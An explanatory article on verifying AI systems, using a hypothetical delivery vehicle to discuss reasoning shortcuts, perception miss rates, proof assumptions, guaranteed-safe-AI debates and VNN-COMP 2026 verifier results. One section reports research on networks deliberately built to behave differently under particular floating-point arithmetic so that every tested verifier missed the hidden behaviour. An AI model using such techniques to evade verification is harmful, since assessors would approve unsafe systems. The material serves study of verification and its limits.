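A scene can contain neither a pedestrian nor a red light, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. A network that always answers correctly must describe the empty scene as empty, but it can describe each of the other three scenes in any of the three ways that lead to "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible schemes for describing the scenes, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. More images of the same four kinds of scene would not rule out any of the shortcuts, since all 27 schemes give the right answer on every image.

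The confusion would be harmless if the vehicle only had to stop or go under this one rule, but it becomes dangerous when someone uses the concepts for anything else. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the network to an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The new rule is correct, but the ambulance would drive at pedestrians because the network classifies them as red lights. The system's explanations would also be wrong, because they would cite a red light that wasn't there as the reason for stopping.

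Mislabelled concepts also undermine verification. The braking layer reacts only to "person ahead". If the network reports a pedestrian as "red light" instead, the layer does not react, even though its proof is still correct.

Rules of the form "if A, then B" allow another kind of shortcut, because such a rule is true whenever A is false. If a developer trains the camera network and the driving policy together, using "if a person is ahead, brake" as a training signal, the camera network can satisfy the rule by never reporting a person.

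### Measuring concepts separately from answers

Researchers have tested how often this happens by scoring the concepts as well as the answers. They usually report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most real cases and raises few false alarms. The table gives scores for DeepProbLog, which uses logical rules to calculate its answers from the network's concepts. The dashcam results come from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), and the others from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024).

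| Task | F1 on answers | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two handwritten digits, with few combinations in training | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Recognising patterns of coloured shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Choosing safe actions in simulated driving | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Choosing safe actions from real dashcam images | 0.71 | 0.39 |

In the digit task, the model almost always got the sum right and the digits wrong. The driving results are less extreme but matter more. Some of the concept errors in the driving task are not shortcuts, because some objects are hard to see. Even so, an assessor who looked only at the model's actions would have greatly overestimated what it could recognise.

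In the 2024 benchmark's ambulance scenario, where the simulated vehicle could cross red lights in emergencies, DeepProbLog's score on answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Models without built-in rules also scored poorly on concepts. An ordinary neural network scored 0.93 on the driving actions and 0.44 on the concepts, although the researchers had to infer its concepts from its internal activity.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested the "if A, then B" shortcut. They removed the label from every handwritten 6 and gave the models a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A method called semantic loss, which adds a penalty for breaking the rule, never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9. It therefore satisfied the rule in 100% of tests but recognised 0% of the 6s, so a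 perfect compliance score can be a warning sign. Four of the seven rule-based methods recognised none of the 6s. A model can learn from the rule only if it classifies some upside-down 6s as 9s. The most successful method did so about two-thirds of the time, and it recognised 97.7% of the 6s.

More data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* describes a digit-addition task in which training covered every pair of digits. The researchers trained 30 accurate models with each of three methods, and between 83% and 100% of them learned a shortcut. When the researchers made the network process each digit separately, none learned one. This fix is easy when each digit has its own image, but harder when objects share an image, as a pedestrian and a traffic light usually do.

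Developers also can't assume that a second training run will learn the same concepts as the first. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) describes a card game in which the 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades are both worth six points. Five runs converged to the same accuracy on the answers but to very different accuracies on the cards. So if the delivery company retrains this kind of network every week, good concepts in one version are only weak evidence that the next version will have them.

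### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

Developers can look for possible shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules. In the driving example, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the rule unchanged, so the network cannot learn from the rule which is which. The method searches for every alternative meaning that fits the rules, then adds rules to exclude the unintended ones. The 2024 benchmark includes a related tool that counts shortcuts. It works on every task except the one with real dashcam images, which is the task most like the delivery vehicle's.

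Adding rules can greatly improve accuracy. Takemura and Inoue trained models on four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These determine 0 and 1, but they also hold if the images of 2, 3 and 4 are read as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Their own method identified 41% of the digits correctly with these four sums and 99.5% with three more.

Adding just 0 + 2 = 2 already leaves only one consistent reading of the digits, so in principle it should have been enough. With this addition, one existing method reached 97%, but Takemura and Inoue's reached only 68%. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% even with all seven sums. Training may therefore fail to find the right concepts even when shortcuts have been eliminated in theory.

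Concept labels are the most direct remedy. People mark which images contain a pedestrian or a red light, and training penalises errors on those concepts as well as on the answers. On the real dashcam images, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 out of 100, while its answer score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Part of the problem was that annotators had often failed to mark the concepts that permit a left turn, so the models learned to miss them too.

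A concept bottleneck is a network that must compute its answer through a layer of named concepts, which people can inspect. A variant that also had some unnamed concepts scored 62.1 on concepts and 70.8 on answers in the same dashcam test, so a model can learn good concepts without losing much accuracy. Unlike DeepProbLog, however, this model did not guarantee that its actions obeyed the traffic rules, because it used learned weights to get from concepts to actions. Marra and colleagues note that bottlenecks also depend on choosing the right vocabulary. If the list contains "pedestrian" but not "wheelchair user", labelling more images will not add the missing concept.

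Because labelling is expensive, researchers have tried to use fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, classify each image by its similarity to a few labelled examples. On handwritten digits, one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.04 to 0.96. On real driving images, 126 labelled examples raised it only from 0.08 to 0.16. Handwritten 3s look roughly alike, but pedestrians vary too much for a few examples to represent them. Another approach uses labels from a pretrained vision model, but any errors in that model's concepts then pass to the new one.

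People can also correct individual concepts while they use a system. A doctor could tell a diagnostic model that a shadow on a scan is not a tumour, and the model could revise its conclusion. The user must understand the concepts and have time to intervene. Nobody can correct the delivery vehicle within 0.2 seconds, so human corrections are useful to the braking layer only as training data.

Developers trained the vehicle's camera network directly on labelled images, which rules out the crudest shortcuts. An assessor should still ask for test results on the "person ahead" signal itself, not only on whether the vehicle stopped, because a vehicle that stopped for a pedestrian at a red light may have stopped only for the light.

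### Five missed people a day

Correct grounding is not the same as perfect detection. Suppose tests show that the camera network has learned the right concept and misses a person in only 1 of 10,000 encounters. A miss here means that the signal stays off throughout the encounter, rather than for a single frame. If the fleet has 50,000 encounters a day, the expected number of misses is

50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 people a day

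or about 1,800 a year. The braking layer does nothing in any of these encounters, and this is exactly what its rule requires, because the signal is off. The enforcement claim is true all year. The real-world claim, that the vehicle stops when a person is ahead, is false five times a day.

A miss does not always lead to a collision, because the driving policy may slow down for another reason or the person may step aside. If one miss in 100 led to a collision, the fleet would hit someone about every 20 days. The true fraction could be one in 10 or one in 1,000, depending on how the policy behaves when the braking layer does not trigger, which the braking proof was designed not to cover.

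For the fleet to miss only one person a year, the network could miss only about 1 in 18 million. Improving the braking layer would not help. A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on detection once the braking proof is complete, even though the proof is easier to show to an assessor.

The average can also hide a higher risk for some people. Suppose 1% of encounters, or 500 a day, involve someone in a wheelchair, and all five misses are among them. The overall miss rate is still 1 in 10,000, but for wheelchair users it is 1 in 100. The same could happen with small children, people in dark clothing or encounters on wet evenings. A certificate that states a single miss rate would therefore leave out information that the people most affected would want.

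### From the assumed environment to the real one

Every proof about a physical machine uses a simplified model of the machine and its surroundings. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the connection to reality as an implication:

(the guarantee holds in the model) and (the assumptions hold for this system in this environment) ⇒ (the guarantee holds in reality)

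If an assumption is false, the proof no longer gives any reason to think the vehicle is safe, though the vehicle may still be safe.

The braking proof assumes how fast people move. The safe distance of 15.3 m allows for someone walking towards the vehicle. Someone running at 4 m/s covers 8.8 m in the 2.2 seconds the vehicle may need to react and stop, so the safe distance becomes 20.8 m. If the designer assumed walking pace, a runner could reach the vehicle while it was still moving, even if the camera, brakes and software all worked properly.

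Li and colleagues examined how researchers state such assumptions. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, dated 2014 to 2024, on cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose software controls physical processes. Of the assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model, such as its structure or accuracy, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, yet assumptions about perception appeared less often with safety guarantees than with performance guarantees.

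The papers seldom stated properties of the neural components. Where they did, they usually gave properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Such a limit is useful for a proof, but a network that never detects anyone also satisfies it. More often, the papers treated the network as just another mathematical function in the model. Li and colleagues point out that when such a guarantee fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible.

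These percentages describe research papers chosen for variety, not certified products. Some papers may also have included perception in a broader assumption about the model, which would make the 8.5% too low. The finding would still matter for certification, because nobody can test an assumption separately until someone has written it down separately.

An assumption should be precise enough to be proved wrong, and "the sensors are reliable" is too vague for that. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that holds only if at most *k* measurements are missing from any *m* in a row. The delivery company could adopt a similar condition, such as at most one missing distance reading in any five, and check it against the vehicle's logs. For the braking layer, an assessor can ask for evidence on each assumption in the full list, which would include the minimum braking force, the maximum delay, the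 error in the measured distance, the top speed of a pedestrian and the miss rate of the camera network.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers hope to obtain guarantees of this form for much more capable AI systems. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of violating it is below some limit.

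The braking layer is a small example. Its world model is the relationship between speed, braking and distance, and its specification is that the vehicle never reaches the person. The verifier is the person or program that checks the induction proof. The goal of guaranteed safe AI is to do the same for systems that act in laboratories, power grids or whole economies.

Andrew Dickson argued against this hope in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it can only be as good as the model that connects them to the world, and nobody has an adequate model for the most serious dangers. For example, to prove that a new sequence from a machine that makes DNA to order is harmless, one would have to predict what the sequence does inside a human body. That would take a model of human biology far beyond anything that exists, and measurements of a real body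 that nobody can make.

Supporters reply that critics are asking for more than the approach promises. In *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, argues that the aim is a guarantee relative to a stated model rather than certainty about the world. The model can be incomplete as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, the braking proof needs no theory of how rubber grips asphalt, only the assumption that the brakes achieve a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², which engineers can test. A monitor can also check for signs that the model is wrong and, if it finds them, switch the system to a safe fallback.

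This answer works well for the brakes but much less well for the camera. A cautious assumption about braking makes the vehicle somewhat slower. The equally cautious assumption about detection is that the camera may miss anyone, and a vehicle built on that assumption could never move. The designer could instead put a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 into the world model, and the verifier could then prove a limit on the probability of a collision. But that rate would come from tests, and the proof would be no more reliable than the tests. So Dickson's objection does not rule out guarantees in general, but it does hold for those that depend on quantities nobody can either measure well or bound cautiously without losing too much performance.

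The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work along these lines in 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. By 2026, the verifier was the most developed of the three parts. AI systems can write long mathematical proofs, and Chiatti and colleagues cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose proofs are checked by the Lean software. This answers the doubt that enough proofs could be written, but not Dickson's objection, because a proof can pass the check even if the model it describes is bad. Chiatti and colleagues write that verifying systems that contain neural networks still often relies on simplified assumptions or very large amounts of computation.

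According to Marra and colleagues, it is still an open problem to determine when guarantees for individual components extend to a complete system. Where full certification isn't feasible, they suggest limits on probabilities, certificates for single components, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. The delivery vehicle could have all three: a tested limit on the camera's miss rate, a proof for the braking layer, and a list of the streets, speeds and weather in which both apply.

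## Proving properties of the network itself

The braking proof does not cover the camera network, so any guarantee about that network's output has to come from its weights. The weights define an exact formula, mostly multiplication and addition, and a program can prove properties of that formula even if people don't understand what the weights mean.

A neural network verifier is a program to which the user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a set of unacceptable outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verifier's task as trying to show that no input in the set produces an unacceptable output. There are usually far too many inputs to test one by one.

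### A proof small enough to do by hand

Most of the networks that verifiers handle contain many copies of a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. A tiny network with one input *x* might compute

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

Suppose *x* can be any number from 0 to 1, and the property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 0.8.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each quantity in turn. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. Since *x* − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5. The method therefore gives *y* an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1, which is not good enough. In fact *y* never gets near 1, because *x* would have to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.5 in the second, but the method does not track that both terms contain the same *x*.

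One remedy is to split the problem at *x* = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on. Below 0.5 the second term is zero, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, plain intervals still give 1. But both ReLUs are now on, so the verifier can keep the terms as expressions in *x* and subtract them:

*y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5

So *y* is at most 0.5 everywhere, and the property is true. Splitting a problem until the bounds on each piece are tight enough is called branch and bound.

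Sometimes a verifier can avoid the split by replacing a ReLU with a straight line that never rises above it. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 0.5) is at least α(*x* − 0.5). It follows that

*y* ≤ *x* − α(*x* − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at *x* = 1, where it equals 1 − α/2. A slope of 0 gives the useless bound of 1 again, but any slope of 0.4 or more proves the property. A slope of 1 gives exactly 0.5. The best current verifiers search for good slopes automatically and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

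Other verifiers enclose the possible values in geometric shapes. According to *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), the shape must contain every value the network could produce at each step. Whatever is true of the whole shape is then true of the network. A popular shape, the zonotope, passes through multiplication and addition without loss, so only the ReLUs make it looser than necessary.

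Exact methods search for a counterexample instead. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. Here it would take the network's formula and the conditions 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 and *y* > 0.8. Each ReLU is either on or off, which makes four cases. With both on, *y* is 0.5. With only the first on, *y* equals *x* and is at most 0.5. With both off, *x* and *y* are 0. The fourth case is impossible, since the second ReLU can't be on while the first is off. No case reaches 0.8, so no counterexample exists. Mixed-integer programming represents the same cases with a variable for each ReLU that must be 0 or 1, and finds the largest possible *y*.

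A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Interval propagation is sound but incomplete, as the failed attempt above illustrates, so it should return "unknown" when it cannot prove a property. An assessor should care much more about soundness than completeness, because an unsound verifier can lead them to approve a dangerous network, whereas incompleteness wastes time.

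### Why verification is hard in the worst case

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good solver rules out most of them in large groups, but no known method can always do so. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

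*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) helps show why, using a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and solving it means choosing true or false for every letter so that each clause contains at least one correct statement. Wurm turns any such puzzle into a ReLU network whose output can reach 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The network's building blocks cut off values above a limit, much as the small network above cuts *x* off at 0.5. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below 1 could therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

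Wurm studies rules extracted from a network to explain it, such as "if the distance is under 12 m and the speed is over 10 m/s, the output is 'brake'". Extraction methods often use sampling and approximation, so the rules may be wrong. Checking whether a rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. One counterexample quickly shows that a rule is false, but no short way is known to confirm in general that a rule is true. For rules built from linear inequalities, it is also co-NP-hard to check whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines the output for every input. An assessor given a readable list of extracted rules therefore still faces a hard problem in verifying them.

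These results concern the worst case. They leave open how often real networks are that hard, which is a question for experiments.

### What people can state precisely enough to prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers, and its benchmarks show fairly well what researchers try to prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest competition. A long-standing benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Each network takes five inputs that describe the encounter and ranks five possible pieces of advice.

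Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write properties that a pilot would understand. For example, the network must not advise that there is no conflict if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The first attempts to verify such properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of about two minutes each. The property was true in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the verifiers found an encounter that violated it. Unlike Christensen and colleagues' check against a lookup table, these proofs also cover encounters between table entries.

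Another benchmark, supplied by Collins Aerospace, contains networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. One property to prove is that the estimate stays within an expected range when the sensor readings are in certain ranges. A third benchmark contains learned safety certificates, which do the same job as the barrier functions described earlier. A certificate is useful only if it is right for every state of the machine, so testing a sample of states is poor evidence. The verifiers reached a definite answer on all 12 certificates and found that half were wrong for at least one state.

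A single pixel means nothing by itself, so the property usually proved for images is local robustness. This means that the network gives the same answer for a particular photograph however its pixel values are changed, as long as none changes by more than a stated amount. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, each of which may stay the same or go up or down by one brightness level, such a proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images (a number with 1,466 digits), all of which look the same to a person.

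Robustness also does not make a network correct, since a network that never detects anyone is perfectly robust. Developers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only the test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. This measure is useful, but it covers only the test images. Each new image from the street needs its own proof, and the competition allowed up to 100 seconds for a typical image, while the delivery vehicle has 0.2 seconds.

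Nobody can prove that the network reports a person whenever an image shows one, because nobody can define exactly which images show one. One workaround is to have a second network generate the images. In a VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates an image of a vehicle at that distance as a camera would see it. The verifier checks whether another network estimates the distance correctly for every combination of these five inputs within small ranges. The winning verifier proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12.

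A similar generator could draw people in front of the delivery vehicle. The resulting proof would be far more relevant than one about pixel noise, because it would cover changes in distance and background. But it would cover only images the generator can draw. If the generator had never learned to draw wheelchairs, the proof would not cover people who use them, and an assessor would have to discover this gap some other way.

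### Results of the 2026 competition

The organisers ran 13 verifiers on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, an unfinished run earned none, and an incorrect answer lost 150. All the verifiers read properties in a shared language called VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that more than a dozen verifiers support it. A new version can also express properties that compare two networks.

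The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled or incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
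| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% is somewhat inflated because almost a third of the instances came from the sentence benchmark, which was easy. Without that benchmark, the winner's share is 91%.

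The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of a classifier with 138 million parameters but failed to prove more than a third of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the large classifier's properties let only one pixel change, and small changes leave most ReLUs firmly on or off, so few need splitting. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also multiply varying quantities together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. Another benchmark rewrites existing networks to compute exactly the same function with more undecided ReLUs, which makes them harder to verify. A developer who expects to need a proof can therefore make it easier by choosing the right design.

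The traffic-sign benchmark is the closest to the delivery vehicle's problem, and it has the worst results. No verifier proved any of its 45 robustness properties. The winner found counterexamples to 36 of them, so those properties are false and even a better verifier could not have proved them. The benchmark's networks use an unusual design in which most weights are either 1 or −1, so the results may not carry over to other sign detectors.

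Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer. Agate gave 955, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and the winner one. The official count combines false proofs with invalid counterexamples, although a false proof could put an unsafe network on the road, while an invalid counterexample only wastes an afternoon of someone's time.

The count may also be too low, because nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, and a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A good score in the competition is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox, for example, searches for the largest and smallest outputs by sampling. Its developer describes its positive answers as high-confidence but unsound, yet 204 of them counted as correct and the tool had only two incorrect results overall.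 Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, compared with the winner's 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would rarely be caught, and ACT gave 10 incorrect answers elsewhere.

Two benchmarks address this weakness. One converts logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and the other hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. The winner's only incorrect answer was on the hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to have more rigorous soundness checks and less tuning of tools to particular benchmarks.

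### The distance to language models

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues argue in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that researchers mostly verify models too simple to resemble the ones people use. They contrast competition networks of up to a few million parameters with language models of hundreds of billions. The largest classifier in the table exceeds their upper figure for competition networks, but a language model with 100 billion parameters would still be over 700 times its size, and more than a million times the size of the transformers in the table, which are the fairer comparison.

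Researchers have made some progress on parts of older language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a method on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The paper examines attention, the operation by which a transformer sets how much each word draws on the others. For the second of the model's 12 layers, the method certified 47.9% of the cases for one type of claim when the inputs could change by at most 0.001, compared with 0.2% for a standard method. These claims concern a single step inside the model under tiny changes and don't cover the text it writes.

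The sentence benchmark takes a more practical approach, verifying only a small network attached to a large one. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 4,000 parameters decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting points. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box. The winner proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found an error in each of the others.

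Neither result is easy to interpret. An error may lie at a point that no real sentence produces, so it could be harmless. A proof doesn't cover a new wording that the language model places outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model. Larger boxes would cover more wordings but also contain more meaningless points.

The wider research literature has the same limits. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, by Newcomb and Ochoa, reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and identifies large models and validation in real settings as persistent gaps. These gaps are less discouraging for the delivery vehicle than for a chatbot, because a camera network can be small. The vehicle's main obstacle is the lack of a definition of a person, which a faster verifier would not provide.

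### Differences between the proved network and the deployed one

A proof usually describes a network that computes with exact numbers, but computers round after almost every step, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. *TAO* (2025) notes that the order of additions can vary between machines, and between runs on the same machine, because processors divide the work differently.

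*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented inputs that violated properties two verifiers had supposedly proved. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it worked normally under some kinds of computer arithmetic and failed under others. Its accuracy was 98.11% in a setting where it was meant to work and 0.11% in one where it was meant to fail. They then tested eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on several such networks. Every configuration missed at least two of the four kinds of hidden behaviour.

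One of the two kinds that every verifier missed depended on numerical precision, which a customer might easily change. The other depended on a rare order of additions that did not occur in any of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, because nobody can list all the orders that a complicated system might use.

The risk this poses depends on who built the network. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so a proof with some margin will still hold. The small network above has a proved maximum of 0.5 against a limit of 0.8, and rounding changes its output by less than one part in a trillion. Someone still has to calculate a bound on the rounding error, because a large network could amplify it. A malicious supplier can design the network to do so, so an assessor who accepts networks from outside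 should not rely on a margin alone.

Szász and colleagues describe what a sound verifier for deployed networks would need, though they do not offer one. The computer would have to perform operations in a fixed order, and the verifier would have to use the same order, precision and rounding. This is becoming more feasible. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several generations of NVIDIA graphics processors round and order their sums, and reproduced the processors' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) pursue guarantees for the rounded computation itself. These requirements are easier to meet in a delivery vehicle than in a data centre, because the vehicle's manufacturer can choose one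 chip and fix the software on it.

Developers also change networks deliberately. To fit a network on a small chip, they often quantize it, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits. The quantized network is a different function from the one in the proof. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* bounds the error that quantization adds. If that error were at most 0.1, the quantized network's output could not exceed 0.6 and the property would still hold. Retraining changes a network more, so a company that retrains its camera network every week needs a new proof each time.

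The verifier may also contain bugs, as the incorrect answers in the competition show. The most promising remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a separate and much simpler program can check. For the small network, the certificate would list the split at *x* = 0.5 and the calculation on each side. The checker would not need any information about how the verifier found the split. Certificates for large networks may be very long because they can involve many cases, but checking each case is routine. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, although Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal. A certificate does not solve the rounding problem unless its rules describe the computer's actual arithmetic.

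The organisers have tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers ran it through the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool still received its points, but the result could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment also rounds, so borderline results still depend on that environment. An assessor could reasonably use the same procedure, with the vehicle's computer as the fixed environment.

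### The cost in accuracy

Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses classifiers trained this way on photographs in ten categories. One network, trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. A delivery company would not accept a camera network that lost a quarter of its accuracy to gain protection against faint noise.

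Specifications with a physical meaning can also be demanding. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) studied models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The models were trained on data from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. They are sums of many simple if-then rules rather than neural networks, and an SMT solver can check them exactly over the whole range of inputs.

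Kumar wrote four specifications. A site whose groundwater is more than 5 m deep should not count as dangerous. Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. A site more than 2.5 km from a river bank or similar edge should not count as dangerous if the shaking is weak. The fourth applies the same rule only to flat ground. The constraints in the table force the predicted risk to move in one direction as a given input increases.

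| Model | Accuracy on test sites | Specifications met |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraints | 82.5% | None |
| Boosted trees, three inputs constrained | 69.3% | Shaking |
| Explainable boosting machine, no constraints | 80.1% | None |
| Explainable boosting machine, shaking constrained | 70.5% | Shaking |
| Explainable boosting machine, all four inputs constrained | 67.2% | All except groundwater |

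The solver found errors that a common explanation method would have hidden. At one site with groundwater 5.65 m deep, the unconstrained trees predicted a 91% chance of sliding, which clearly violated the first specification. The explanation method ranked groundwater as the least important of the four inputs. An engineer reading the explanation would have seen strong shaking and a steep slope, and might well have found the prediction reasonable.

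None of these models met all four specifications, and the one that came closest lost 12.9 percentage points of accuracy. It narrowly failed the groundwater specification, predicting a 50.3% chance of sliding at a groundwater depth of 5.003 m. One extra line of code that predicted no sliding wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m would fix this without breaking the other three specifications. This uses the output restriction described earlier and would affect only the few sites with such deep groundwater. Most of the accuracy loss comes from a constraint on the whole model, the requirement that stronger shaking never lowers the risk. Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth having, because all the test sites come from the same earthquake, and the unconstrained models may have learned patterns specific to Christchurch that would make them less accurate elsewhere.

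The four specifications are also incomplete, because none requires the model to detect a dangerous site. A model that answered "no danger" everywhere would meet all of them. It would be right about 58% of the time, the share of sites where the ground did not slide. Kumar states that the specifications are necessary conditions and do not guarantee a correct model. For any list of proved properties, an assessor should ask whether a useless model could satisfy them all.

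### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write both formal proofs and verification software. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, settling 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, with no incorrect answers. The winner builds on a line of research that goes back to 2018, so producing a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to.

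Vibecheck's answers are still not machine-checked proofs. The evidence for its soundness is its test record, and SobolBox had a good record despite being unsound. A proof assistant such as Lean provides stronger assurance because it checks every proof step itself.

For the braking layer, this should reduce the cost of a proof to almost nothing. If the designer changes the brakes or the decision interval, an AI system can adapt the induction argument and Lean can check it the same day. Networks fit into proof assistants much less easily. Daggitt (2025), a researcher who works on the language for stating network properties, calls direct proofs of this kind infeasible, because networks are huge and lack meaningful parts that a proof could treat one at a time. In a later talk, Daggitt (2026) warned that merely writing a network down may crash the proof assistant. (Attempts to find meaningful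 parts, and to build proofs on them, belong to interpretability research.)

Dividing the work between two programs seems more practical. A fast verifier, perhaps written by AI, would search for the proof and produce a certificate, and a small checker, itself proved correct in a proof assistant, would confirm the certificate. AI could make both programs easier to build, and might find better ways to split a problem than people have. The hardness results still apply, because they limit every general search method, including any that AI invents.

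Making proofs easier to produce does not help anyone decide what to prove. Field studies had found that surface effects become negligible below 3 to 4 m, and Kumar added a margin to set the groundwater limit at 5 m. The solver would have checked a limit of 4 m just as easily. The right limit depends on what happens to soil in an earthquake, and a proof about the model contains no information on that.

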